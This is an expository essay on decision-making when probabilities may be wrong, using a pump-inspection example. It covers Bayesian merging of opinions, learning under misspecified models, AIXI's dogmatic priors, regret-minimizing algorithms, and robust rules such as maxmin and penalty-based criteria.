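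## Whether learning closes the gap

A forecaster can stay calibrated by randomizing forecasts without learning anything about pumps. If an engineer updates on her pump records, her credences might approach the true chances. Whether they do depends on which hypotheses she starts with and on whether her choices let her see the evidence she needs.

### Merging of opinions

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result in favour of learning in 1962. Take an agent who watches an endless series of results and conditionalizes on each one. Suppose she gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under the true process. This includes events that concern the whole series, such as the failure rate settling at 0.2. Her forecasts will then merge with those of someone who knows the process. If $P$ is her prior, $Q$ is the true process and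 $A$ is any event that concerns later results, then with true probability 1

$$\sup_A \big|P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big| \to 0$$

The engineer meets the condition if she considers a finite list of hypotheses and one of them is true. Suppose she gives credence 0.999 to a failure chance of 0.05 and credence 0.001 to the true chance of 0.2. Her probability for any event is then at least a thousandth of its true probability, so the theorem applies.

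An agent who spreads her credence smoothly over all possible pump failure rates gives each exact rate probability zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that her forecasts of the entire future then never merge with the truth. Her forecast for the next pump still approaches the true failure rate of 0.2, which is all she needs to decide whether to inspect that pump.

The theorem gives no upper limit on how long merging takes. Each failure multiplies the engineer's odds on the 0.2 hypothesis by 4, and each pump that keeps running multiplies them by 0.84. She will start inspecting when her credence in that hypothesis passes 1/3, since her credence in failure is then 0.05 + 0.15/3 = 0.1. If one pump in five fails, this takes about 45 pumps, and she gives up an expected 10 on each. If she had started with a credence of one in a million, it would take about 95. For any number of pumps,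 some prior that meets the condition takes longer.

QuantEcon simulated two agents who started out disagreeing about a coin, one expecting heads a ninth of the time and the other eight-ninths. The largest difference between their probabilities for any future event still averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. But after 500 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differed by only 0.014. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about the long run, which matters less to someone deciding one toss at a time.

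The engineer also can't use her own credences to confirm that her prior meets the condition, because she gives no probability to a hypothesis she hasn't thought of. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) offers a partial check that doesn't require knowing the true process. If two forecasters' predictions fail to converge, someone can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against her forecasts. The check doesn't help when both forecasters leave out the same hypothesis.

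### When the true hypothesis is missing

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens to an agent who has left out the truth. Suppose she thinks that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6, and gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. The coin is in fact fair. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, her odds on 0.6 against 0.3 are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{h}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{n-h}$$

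Each head doubles her odds that the chance of heads is 0.6 rather than 0.3, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7, so one of each multiplies them by 8/7. If she starts at even odds, her odds after 100 tosses with 50 heads are nearly 800 to 1. In the long run, she becomes certain that the chance is 0.6.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also gave the cost of a wrong credence to the logarithmic bettor, determines which hypothesis wins. For each of hers, the divergence from the fair coin is

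$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.020, \qquad 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.087$$

The logarithm of her odds grows on average by the difference, 0.067 per toss. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo 2014) uses the same argument for any two hypotheses. Berk's theorem is the general result that an agent's credence concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the true process.

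Suppose that before each toss someone offers her, for 0.55, a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. At first her credence in heads is 0.45, and she rightly refuses. After 26 tosses with 13 heads, it is just above 0.55, so she starts buying. From then on she loses an average of 0.05 per toss, because the true chance is 0.5, though she comes to expect a gain of nearly that much. A thousand tosses with 500 heads would be very surprising if the chance were 0.6, but far more surprising if it were 0.3, and she considers only these two hypotheses. She would have done better to learn nothing, because the hypothesis that fits the tosses best raises her credence above the ticket's price, while the one she rejects would have kept it below.

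Berk's theorem doesn't determine which hypothesis the agent will come to believe when several fit equally well. If she had considered 0.4 and 0.6, her credence would have swung between them forever. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, studies a continuum of hypotheses, many of them tied. In one of his examples, a worker can explain her poor results by a complete lack of ability, or by real ability that her circumstances exactly cancel. The data support both explanations equally, but she comes to believe the first because it needs only one coincidence. In models with infinitely many dimensions, an agent's credence need not concentrate on the best-fitting hypothesis without extra assumptions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

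### Options the agent never tries

In many decisions, an agent gets evidence about an option only if she takes it. Suppose that in each round she can take a safe option, which she knows has a 0.5 chance of paying 1, or a risky one. The risky option's true chance of paying 1 is 0.8, but she has a credence of only 1/3 that it is 0.8 and a credence of 2/3 that it is 0.2. Her credence that the risky option will pay is therefore 0.4. If she considers only the current round's payoff, she takes the safe option every time, at a regret of 0.3 per round, and never learns anything about the risky one.

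This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins. She predicts everything she sees as well as anyone could, but she never sees what the risky option would have paid. Economists call such behaviour self-confirming, because the evidence it produces is consistent with the beliefs that led to it.

An agent who cares about later rounds has a reason to try the risky option. Doing so lowers her expected payoff in the first round by 0.1. It pays with probability 0.4, and if it does, her credence that it will pay again rises to 0.6, and she can expect at least 0.1 more in every later round than the safe option would give. The expected gain from a trial is therefore at least 0.04 per later round, so a trial is worthwhile if three or more rounds remain after it.

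Patience makes her less likely to get stuck, but doesn't rule it out. If each round matters to her 0.75 times as much as the one before, she will try the risky option and abandon it if its failures ever outnumber its successes. Since the chance of success is 0.8, this happens with probability 1/4. If the factor is 0.95, she abandons it only if failures ever outnumber successes by two, which happens with probability 1/16. For any factor below 1, enough failures will make her return to the safe option for good.

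She can avoid this by exploring on purpose. If she picks an option at random in one round out of ten, she will almost certainly learn the truth. But she will still take the worse option in one round out of twenty, which loses her an average of 0.015 per round. She can make this average loss approach zero by exploring only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because she then never stops exploring but does so in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

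### Experimenting with a wrong model

Exploration can't supply a hypothesis the agent has left out. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises or criticizes students after a first test and then sees how they do on a second. The two results are independent, and nothing she says affects them. If she criticizes students who score below average and praises those who score above, the criticized students will improve by an average of 0.8 standard deviations and the praised students will decline by the same amount. Her model ignores regression to the mean, so she concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. Although she regularly tries both and sees the results, she ends up criticizing even some students who did well.

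A wrong model is sometimes harmless. In another of their examples, a worker wrongly thinks that the marginal tax rate is the same at every income. She uses her tax bills to estimate the correct average marginal rate around her income, so she works the right amount. But a colleague who mistakes the average rate for the marginal rate works too much under a progressive tax.

With some models, no choice is stable. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so her average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. She believes that sales are $a - b \times \text{price}$, but she considers only values of $a$ from 33 to 40 and of $b$ from 3 to 3.5, which exclude the true values of 42 and 4. If she always charges 2, her best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, for a revenue of 100,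 so she raises the price. If she always charges 10, every line that fits predicts that she would earn more at 2, so she lowers it again. Nyarko studied a special case of this problem in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991), and Jin credits him with showing that such an agent may switch between actions forever.

Esponda and Pouzo call a way of acting a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is best according to some belief that gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data it produces. They prove that every such problem has at least one equilibrium, and that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles at one. The monopolist's only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. Her best-fitting line then has $a = 40$ and $b = 10/3$, and predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price. Charging 10 this often costs her an average of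 1.3 per period.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that behaviour settles in certain models where actions vary continuously and a single number summarizes the agent's beliefs. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, characterize beliefs without assuming that behaviour settles.

Jin reports that Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack found in 2017 that a patient agent's beliefs may fail to converge where a short-sighted agent's would. Lanzani showed in 2025 that an agent's concern that her model is misspecified can drive her into cycles if that concern depends on her experience. Jin proves that cycles can occur even when the true hypothesis is on the agent's list, but only if it belongs to a set to which her prior gives probability zero.

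### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

One response to misspecification is to consider every hypothesis that a computer could express. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, gives some prior probability to every computable environment, with more for those that a shorter program can describe. It then takes the actions with the highest expected total future reward. No computer could run it exactly. A program's length depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. For an agent that only predicts a computable sequence, this choice matters little, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

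Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such protection when it acts. They start with any computable policy π, however poor, and an ordinary AIXI prior, which they write as a mixture ξ of all the environments. They then construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of zero forever once it does anything else. Their dogmatic prior is

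$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

ν and ξ give every observation the same probability as long as AIXI follows π, so its credence in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) whatever it observes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range, so departing from π has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects to get more than ε by doing so.

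With ε = 0.1, AIXI has a credence of 0.91 that any departure from π will end all reward, so it expects at most 0.09 from departing. If π is to always take the safe option, AIXI expects 0.5 from following it and never tries the option that pays 0.8. In a game that rewards correct predictions of bits, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of them right, when random guessing would get half. An AIXI that cared only about its next reward would predict well, because the threat of losing later rewards wouldn't deter it. Patience therefore prevents experiment here, although it led the agent with the safe and risky options to experiment.

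The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is a policy's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by an AIXI prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as possible on a measure that uses another prior, and that a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as possible for a suitable prior. AIXI also passes Wald's test, since no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter call this Pareto optimality, but they prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, since for each policy there are environments that reward it and punish its rivals.

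AIXI remains optimal only by its own prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as getting the highest expected reward on average under that prior, not the highest in every environment. The engineer's plug-in policy is optimal in the same way by her credence of 0.05.

### Replies and later agents

A defender of AIXI can object that a machine with a built-in threat is contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the dogmatic machine is unnatural, but they find it hard to say which machines are natural. One idea is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. The dogmatic machine can meet this condition. It can imitate the standard machine with a 4-bit program when ε = 0.1, and the standard machine can imitate it with a short program if π is simple. The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

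Restricting the environments can help. Leike and Hutter note that if the agent can recover from every mistake and looks ever further ahead, the best policy under its prior becomes optimal in the long run. But using a smaller class of hypotheses isn't enough by itself. Their original proof requires the mixture ξ to be in the agent's class of environments, but Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to classes that don't contain it.

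Most later work adds exploration. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current credences, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites Thompson sampling as a way to ease the problem of dogmatic priors. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp alternates between exploring and following the Bayesian policy. Its average shortfall from the best available policy goes to zero in every computable environment.

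Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. BayesExp has to take actions that it already considers likely to lose it a great deal of reward. An agent can also meet the standard by entering a trap, such as a state where every action gives a reward of zero. No action there is better than any other, so the agent's shortfall is zero from then on.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose an agent that predicts the rewards of its actions without modelling the rest of its environment, and acts at random at a fixed rate. They prove that its parameters can be set so that its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen level. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can achieve this for levels below 1/4. Kim and Lee's proof relies on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, so the agent must give positive probability to the correct account of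 its future rewards. This condition is hard to meet because those rewards depend on the agent's own later choices. The standard still compares the agent with the best it can do from its present position, so it doesn't penalize falling into a trap.

### Guarantees that need no true prior

An agent can get a guarantee even if none of her hypotheses is true, provided she aims only to do nearly as well as whichever policy on a chosen list turns out best. Her regret is her actual total loss minus that policy's total loss, so she can define it without referring to chances.

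One method, called Hedge, starts with equal weights on $N$ rivals. After each round, the agent multiplies each rival's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss that rival would have had and η is a small constant. She then picks a rival at random in proportion to the weights and does what it recommends. If losses vary within a range of 1 and she chooses η to suit the number of rounds $T$, then

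$$\text{her expected total loss} \;\le\; \text{the best rival's total loss} + \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

This holds for every series of events, as long as nobody who controls the events can see her random choices in advance.

Suppose the agent who was offered tickets on the fair coin uses Hedge with two rivals, "always buy" and "never buy". Never buying loses nothing, so over 10,000 tosses she loses at most 59 on average, compared with about 500 if she relies on her hypotheses of 0.3 and 0.6. Hedge protects her because it only needs one rival to do well. Her two hypotheses were both false, and learning selected the one that was worse for this bet.

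The guarantee only compares the engineer's losses with those of the rivals on her list. In the mixed store, if her rivals are "always inspect" and "always skip", she will lose about 10 per pump in the long run, although sorting the pumps by type would reduce this to 6. She has to think of the rivals herself, but she can add many of them because the bound grows only with the square root of ln $N$. This bound also requires her to know what each rival would have lost. If she sees only the result of the option she took, she has to explore, and the bounds grow faster with the number of options.

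The comparison also leaves out how her own acts affect later events. Suppose a supplier sends pumps with a 0.02 chance of failing to customers who inspected their last pump, and with a 0.09 chance to those who didn't. An engineer who always skips inspection loses 9 per pump on average. Inspecting those same pumps would have cost 10 each, so she has no regret on average against a rival who always inspects. But if she had inspected every other pump, she would have paid 10 for one and lost an expected 2 on the next, for an average of 6.

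Finally, the bound is useful only over many decisions. For the engineer's single pump, the bound is 59 when losses can reach 100, far more than the 10 she gives up by acting on her credence of 0.05. To protect herself in one decision, she would have to use her credences differently, for example by allowing for the worst probability she can't rule out.

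## Decision rules that allow for wrong probabilities

An engineer who doubts her credence of 0.05 may still be able to say which chances of failure she takes seriously. Suppose they run from 0 to 0.15. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it by a set of probability functions, here one for each number in the interval. Inspecting loses 10, while skipping has an expected loss anywhere from 0 to 15, so each act is better on some of her probabilities and expected utility theory doesn't determine which to choose. She could conclude that either choice is permissible or adopt a further rule that picks one.

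### The worst case and the largest regret

The expected loss from skipping rises in a straight line with the chance of failure, so she only has to look at the two ends of the interval:

| | Loss if the chance is 0 | Loss if the chance is 0.15 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Skip | 0 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

If she wants the best worst case, she inspects, because her worst case is 15 if she inspects and 10 if she skips. If she wants to minimize her largest possible regret, she skips, because that regret is 5 if she skips and 10 if she inspects. Both rules are cautious, but the first guards against a poor result and the second against doing much worse than the other option would have done.

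Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the standard defence of the worst-case rule. If $C$ is the agent's set of probability functions, she ranks acts by

$$V(a) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_i p(E_i)\,u(x_i)$$

The rule fits some choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single credence explains this, since red and black from the second urn can't both be less than 50% likely. But someone who allows for anything from 40% to 60% red in the second urn, and judges each bet by its worst case, values a bet on either color from that urn at 0.4 of the prize, so she prefers the first urn both times.

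Ordinary expected utility theory requires that if an agent prefers one act to another, she still prefers it when a lottery sometimes replaces both with the same third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same result whatever happens. They add a condition called uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. In the second urn, a bet on red and a bet on black are equally good. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between them, she has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.4. These two conditions and the usual ones imply that an agent chooses as if she maximized worst-case expected utility over some set of probabilities. That set is unique unless she is indifferent between all acts.

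Like Savage's probabilities, the set comes from her own preferences, and the theorem does not require it to include the true chance. The pump's true chance of 0.2 lies outside the interval from 0 to 0.15. The engineer who looks at the worst case still inspects, as she should. The one who minimizes her largest regret skips the inspection and has a regret of 10, twice the maximum she calculated.

In a choice between two acts, minimizing the largest regret amounts to acting on the midpoint of the interval. If the interval runs from $a$ to $b$ and includes the threshold, the largest regret is $10 - 100a$ for inspecting and $100b - 10$ for skipping. She therefore inspects when the midpoint, $(a+b)/2$, is above 0.1. Here it is 0.075, so she skips. She can lower her largest regret further by inspecting with probability 1/3, which makes it 3.3 at either end of the interval.

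With more than two acts, the rule behaves oddly, because an option the engineer rejects can change her choice between the others. Suppose an insurer offers, for a premium of 12, to pay 170 if an uninspected pump fails. Buying this policy and skipping the inspection has an expected loss of 12 if the chance of failure is 0, and 12 + 15 − 25.5 = 1.5 if the chance is 0.15. The largest regret is now 15 − 1.5 = 13.5 for skipping without insurance, 12 for skipping with it, and still 10 for inspecting, so the engineer inspects. She turns the insurance down, but without the offer she would have skipped the inspection. The worst-case rule avoids this because it gives each act a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives.

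### A penalty for unlikely probabilities

An interval has hard edges. The engineer guards fully against a chance of 0.15 and not at all against 0.16. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule without edges for people who distrust their models, a concern they discuss in work such as Hansen and Sargent (2001). The agent keeps her credence as a reference point and imagines an opponent who may replace it with any other probability, at a price that rises with the distance between them. Measuring that distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, she values an act at

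$$V(a) = \min_p \left\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u] + \theta D(p \,\|\, c) \right\} = -\theta \ln \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[e^{-u/\theta}\right]$$

where $c$ is her own probability function and a smaller θ expresses more distrust. The formula on the right needs only her own probabilities. With a credence of 0.05 and θ = 50, skipping is worth

$$-50 \ln\left(0.05\,e^{2} + 0.95\right) \approx -13.9$$

Inspecting is worth −10 whatever the probabilities are, so she inspects. The opponent's most damaging choice in this case is 0.28, since a higher probability would cost him more than it cost her. Other values of θ give different results:

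| θ | Probability the opponent chooses | Value of skipping | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 | −5.2 | Skip |
| 100 | 0.125 | −8.2 | Skip |
| 50 | 0.280 | −13.9 | Inspect |
| 20 | 0.887 | −42.5 | Inspect |

As θ grows, the value approaches the ordinary expected utility of −5. Her choice changes at a θ of about 73.

If the pump's chance of failing is 0.2, this caution saves her an expected 10, but if it is 0.05, she pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. The caution lowers her costs on average only if more than a third of the pumps she rates at 0.05 have a chance of 0.2 and the rest have a chance of 0.05. If she believed that, however, her credence would already be above 0.1, and she would inspect under the plug-in policy without any penalty.

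Her distrust also depends on the size of the stakes. If an inspection cost 1 and a failure lost 10, the threshold would still be 0.1. But with θ = 50 and a credence of 0.05, skipping would be worth −0.55 and inspecting −1, so she would skip. Someone who maximizes expected utility, or who looks at the worst case in an interval, makes the same choice at both scales.

### Forecasts with a known margin of error

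The engineer may know more about her forecasts than about her pump. Suppose a long record shows that, whatever probability she states, the frequency of failure is never more than 0.15 away from it. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, work out which threshold an agent like this should use. They pick the one with the smallest worst-case regret over all forecasters and populations that respect the bound, comparing it with the threshold that would have been best in hindsight. If the bound is α and the ordinary threshold is $t$, the new threshold for small $t$ is

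$$t' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le \alpha/2 \\ 2t - \alpha & \text{if } \alpha/2 \le t \le \alpha \\ t & \text{if } \alpha \le t \le 1-\alpha \end{cases}$$

A mirror-image adjustment applies when $t$ is close to 1. For the pump, $t$ is 0.1 and α is 0.15, so the threshold drops to 2 × 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.05.

The formula depends on the middle of the interval of frequencies compatible with the forecast. With a margin of error of 0.15, a forecast of 0.3 is compatible with frequencies from 0.15 to 0.45. The middle is still 0.3, so the possible error gives the engineer no reason to change what she does. A forecast of 0.05 is compatible with frequencies from 0 to 0.2, because frequencies can't be negative, and the middle of that interval is 0.1. The engineer's credence is exactly at the adjusted threshold, and both acts have a maximum regret of 10. With any larger margin of error, she should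 inspect.

Knowing only that her error *averages* at most 0.15 is much less useful, because a few forecasts could be off by much more. Rothblum and Yona's formula for that case moves the pump threshold to the bottom of the scale, so she would inspect almost everything.

They tested the adjustment on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. When they trained a model on a small part of the data, the adjusted thresholds led to better decisions than the ordinary ones. With more training data the model was better calibrated, and allowing for a large error made the decisions considerably less valuable. They also trained a model that ignored whether patients had lacked oxygen. It was less well calibrated for those who had, and at some thresholds using it was worse than treating everyone or no one. An allowance of 0.2 for the average error removed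 nearly all of this harm. The method helps when the allowance is about right, but an agent who knew her error well might be able to correct the forecasts directly.

### Partly calibrated forecasts

Often an agent knows only that her forecasts pass certain tests. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, ask how she should act on them. Let $f(X)$ be the forecast for case $X$ and let $Y$ be the outcome. Each test is a function $h$ that gives a weight to each possible forecast, and the forecaster passes if

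$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\big] = 0$$

If $h$ is always 1, the test requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency. If she passes for every possible $h$, she is fully calibrated. Full calibration is feasible for a yes-or-no event, but the data needed to calibrate an existing forecaster without making it less accurate grow exponentially with the number of outcomes it predicts.

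The agent considers every way the true frequencies could depend on her forecasts, given the tests she has passed, and picks the policy whose worst-case expected utility is highest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this policy replaces each forecast $v$ with a worst-case value $q^*(v)$, then takes the act that would be best if $q^*(v)$ were correct. If she has passed no tests, she ignores the forecasts and prepares for the worst case. Under full calibration, $q^*(v) = v$, so she follows the plug-in policy.

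They also prove that she can follow the plug-in policy long before she is fully calibrated. She needs only decision calibration, which requires that, for each available act, her average forecast match the observed frequency among the cases in which she would take that act. Suppose the engineer gives eighty pumps a 0.04 probability of failing and twenty pumps 0.09. She skips all of them, expecting 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 failures and a loss of 500. If five do fail, she meets this condition, even if all five are among the twenty.

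The theorem holds because the plug-in policy loses the 500 she predicted wherever the five failures fall, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. Every forecast might be correct, and then no other policy does better. If she inspected the twenty pumps, for example, she would lose only 200 with all the failures among them, but 700 with all the failures among the other eighty. Skipping every pump may therefore not be best in fact, since inspecting the twenty would save 300 in the first case, but the theorem shows that she couldn't have relied on that saving with what she knew. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) extends the argument to controllers that plan from forecasts.

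When forecasts are not decision calibrated, the robust policy can differ from the plug-in policy. For example, if the forecasts are correct only on average within certain ranges, the agent should replace each forecast with the average for its range.

Kiyani and colleagues tried their rule on two sets of data, one about bicycle rentals and one about Californian house prices. They trained a neural network to minimize squared error, which makes its forecasts approximately pass the test $h(v) = v$ without further adjustment. On ordinary test data, the robust policy's average utility was 2% lower than the plug-in policy's for bicycles (0.463 against 0.474) and 4% lower for houses (0.207 against 0.216). They then altered the outcomes to hurt the plug-in policy as much as possible while the forecasts still passed the test. On the altered data, the robust policy's average utility was 5% higher for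 bicycles (0.412 against 0.393) and 7% higher for houses (0.166 against 0.155). The robust policy did better only under changes designed to do harm, and the experiments did not measure how often such changes happen by themselves.

A worst-case rule can also combine forecasts from several experts. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026), a decision-maker knows that each expert is calibrated but not how their errors are related. She can use linear programming to find the policy with the best worst-case guarantee. This guarantee is at least as good as the one from the best single expert, since she could follow that expert and ignore the others.

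### Who chooses the set?

One objection to these rules is that they replace one doubtful number with others. The engineer doubted her 0.05, but nothing has shown that her interval should end at 0.15 or that θ should be 50. Data can help. Simeone recommends worst-case decisions over a set of plausible distributions when an agent has a limited sample and makes no assumptions about its source. But the engineer still has to decide which distributions are plausible. Suppose she has seen a number of uninspected pumps run without failure, and she excludes any chance of failure that would have made this record too improbable. Under the worst-case rule, she stops inspecting after 22 pumps if "too improbable" means below 10%, after 29 if it means below 5%, and after 44 if it means below 1%.

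The form of the penalty also matters. Measuring distance with the Gini index instead gives a rule that subtracts the variance of an act's utility, divided by 2θ, from its expected utility. For small risks, this rule is nearly the same as Hansen and Sargent's. But with a credence of 0.05 and θ = 50, the value of skipping is −5 − 475/100 = −9.75, which is just high enough for the engineer to skip.

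Defenders can answer that a single credence is no less arbitrary. After six pumps without a failure, two standard starting points gave the engineer probabilities of 0.125 and 0.071, which led to opposite choices. Even Al-Najjar and Weinstein, two prominent critics of these rules, accept something like this. They write in *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them, and they credit Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing this weakness.

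A more serious problem is that the worst-case rule discards information the engineer has. Suppose she is 99% confident that the pump's chance of failing is 0.02 and 1% confident that it is 0.15. Her expected loss from skipping is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 15 = 2.13. But if she describes her opinion only as an interval from 0.02 to 0.15, the rule has her pay 10 to avoid a worst-case expected loss of 15. Now suppose she forecasts 0.02 for half the pumps in the mixed store and 0.38 for the rest, but knows only that her average of 0.2 is right. Under the rule of Kiyani and colleagues, she acts on 0.2 for every pump and loses 10 on each. If her forecasts were correct, acting on them separately would have reduced the average loss to 6. She can defend ignoring an untested forecast, but ignoring her own considered view that 0.15 is very unlikely is harder to defend.

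### The engineer who won't look at the lamp

The worst-case rule can also make an agent avoid free information. Suppose the engineer has a precise credence of 0.08 that a pump will fail, so she plans to skip it. A lamp on the pump shows red half the time and green half the time, and she has no idea whether the colour is correlated with failure. The probabilities of failure given red and given green must average 0.08, but each could be anything from 0 to 0.16.

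If she looks at the lamp and updates every probability function in her set, her credence widens to the interval from 0 to 0.16, whichever colour she sees. Philosophers call this dilation. The largest expected loss from skipping is now 16, so she inspects and loses 10. She could foresee this before looking, when every probability function in her set gave an expected loss of 8 for skipping regardless of the colour. She would therefore accept an extra loss of up to 2 to keep the lamp covered. An engineer who minimizes her largest regret avoids this problem in this example, because the middle of the interval is still 0.08.

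Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would call absurd. They explain the choices as a habit that is sensible in ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it. People learn to avoid such bets and go on avoiding them in experiments where nobody can rig anything.

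Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these agents do value information, but also value the ability to commit themselves. If the engineer could bind herself to skip before looking, the lamp would do her no harm. Refusing to look keeps her from later abandoning the plan. This makes her refusal understandable, like an overspender's decision to leave her credit card at home. But it doesn't show that a rational agent should need such protection, especially when she knows that she will learn nothing definite about the pump from either colour.

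Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that the theory lacks a useful account of how its "beliefs" change with evidence. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the engineer considers chances of 0.02 and 0.2, and her set contains every way of dividing her credence between them, short of certainty in either. However many pumps she watches, updating leaves this set unchanged, so the worst case stays at almost 0.2 and she never stops inspecting. She can learn if she starts with a narrower set, say credences between 0.1 and 0.9 in the higher chance, but then she has to justify those limits.

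### Axioms for models known to be wrong

One way to defend the penalty rule is to show that it follows from principles an agent has reason to accept. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent who has a set $Q$ of serious models and suspects that none of them is correct. If the engineer considers only failure chances of 0.02 and 0.08 when the true chance is 0.2, applying the worst-case rule to those two models doesn't help her, because the worst case is then an expected loss of 8.

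The theory gives her two rankings of acts. One records the comparisons she can justify to other people, and it may leave some acts unranked. The other governs what she does, and it must rank everything. Two main axioms connect them:

- Consistency: if she can justify ranking one act at least as high as another, she ranks it at least as high when she chooses.
- Caution: unless she can justify ranking an uncertain act at least as high as a sure one, she ranks the sure one at least as high when she chooses.

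With further conditions on how the rankings relate to her models, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that she values an act by its worst case over all probability functions, with a penalty for their distance from the nearest model in $Q$. If the penalty is Hansen and Sargent's, this becomes

$$V(a) = \min_{q \in Q} \left\{ -\theta \ln \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{-u/\theta}\right] \right\}$$

With θ = 50, skipping is worth −6.0 under the model with a chance of 0.02 and −20.6 under the model with a chance of 0.08. Skipping beats the −10 from inspecting under the first model but not the second, so she can't justify preferring it. Inspecting has a certain result, so she inspects out of caution. This is the right choice, even though the true hypothesis is missing from her list.

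The theorem also shows that if an agent in this framework keeps Gilboa and Schmeidler's condition about mixtures with a sure act, she must trust her models completely and consider only the worst case among them. To express any fear that they are all wrong, she has to give up that condition, which is why her choices may change with the scale of the stakes. But she can still rely on her models for some comparisons, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove in the working-paper version. Under a broad class of penalties, including Hansen and Sargent's, she prefers to bet on one event over another if every model makes the first at least as probable.

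These results are a reply to the charge that the rule is an improvised formula, but they don't determine θ. The penalty comes from the agent's preferences, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe fear of misspecification as a matter of taste. An opponent can also reject the caution axiom, since it resolves every doubt in favour of a sure act, and the two sides disagree about whether doubt should favour the sure act. Later in the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues relax this axiom and obtain a more general criterion that includes a Bayesian version. The axioms don't help with the lamp either. In the paper's main example, about investment, the agent commits to a plan at the start, and they note that they chose this set-up to avoid the question of consistency over time.

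### Corrected inputs or a different theory

In the pump decision, each of these rules gives the same choice as expected utility with some other probability. The engineer who looks at the worst case chooses as if her credence were 0.15, and the one who minimizes her largest regret chooses as if it were 0.075. To tell whether a rule only corrects the probability, we have to check whether the same correction also matches the rule's choices in the engineer's other decisions.

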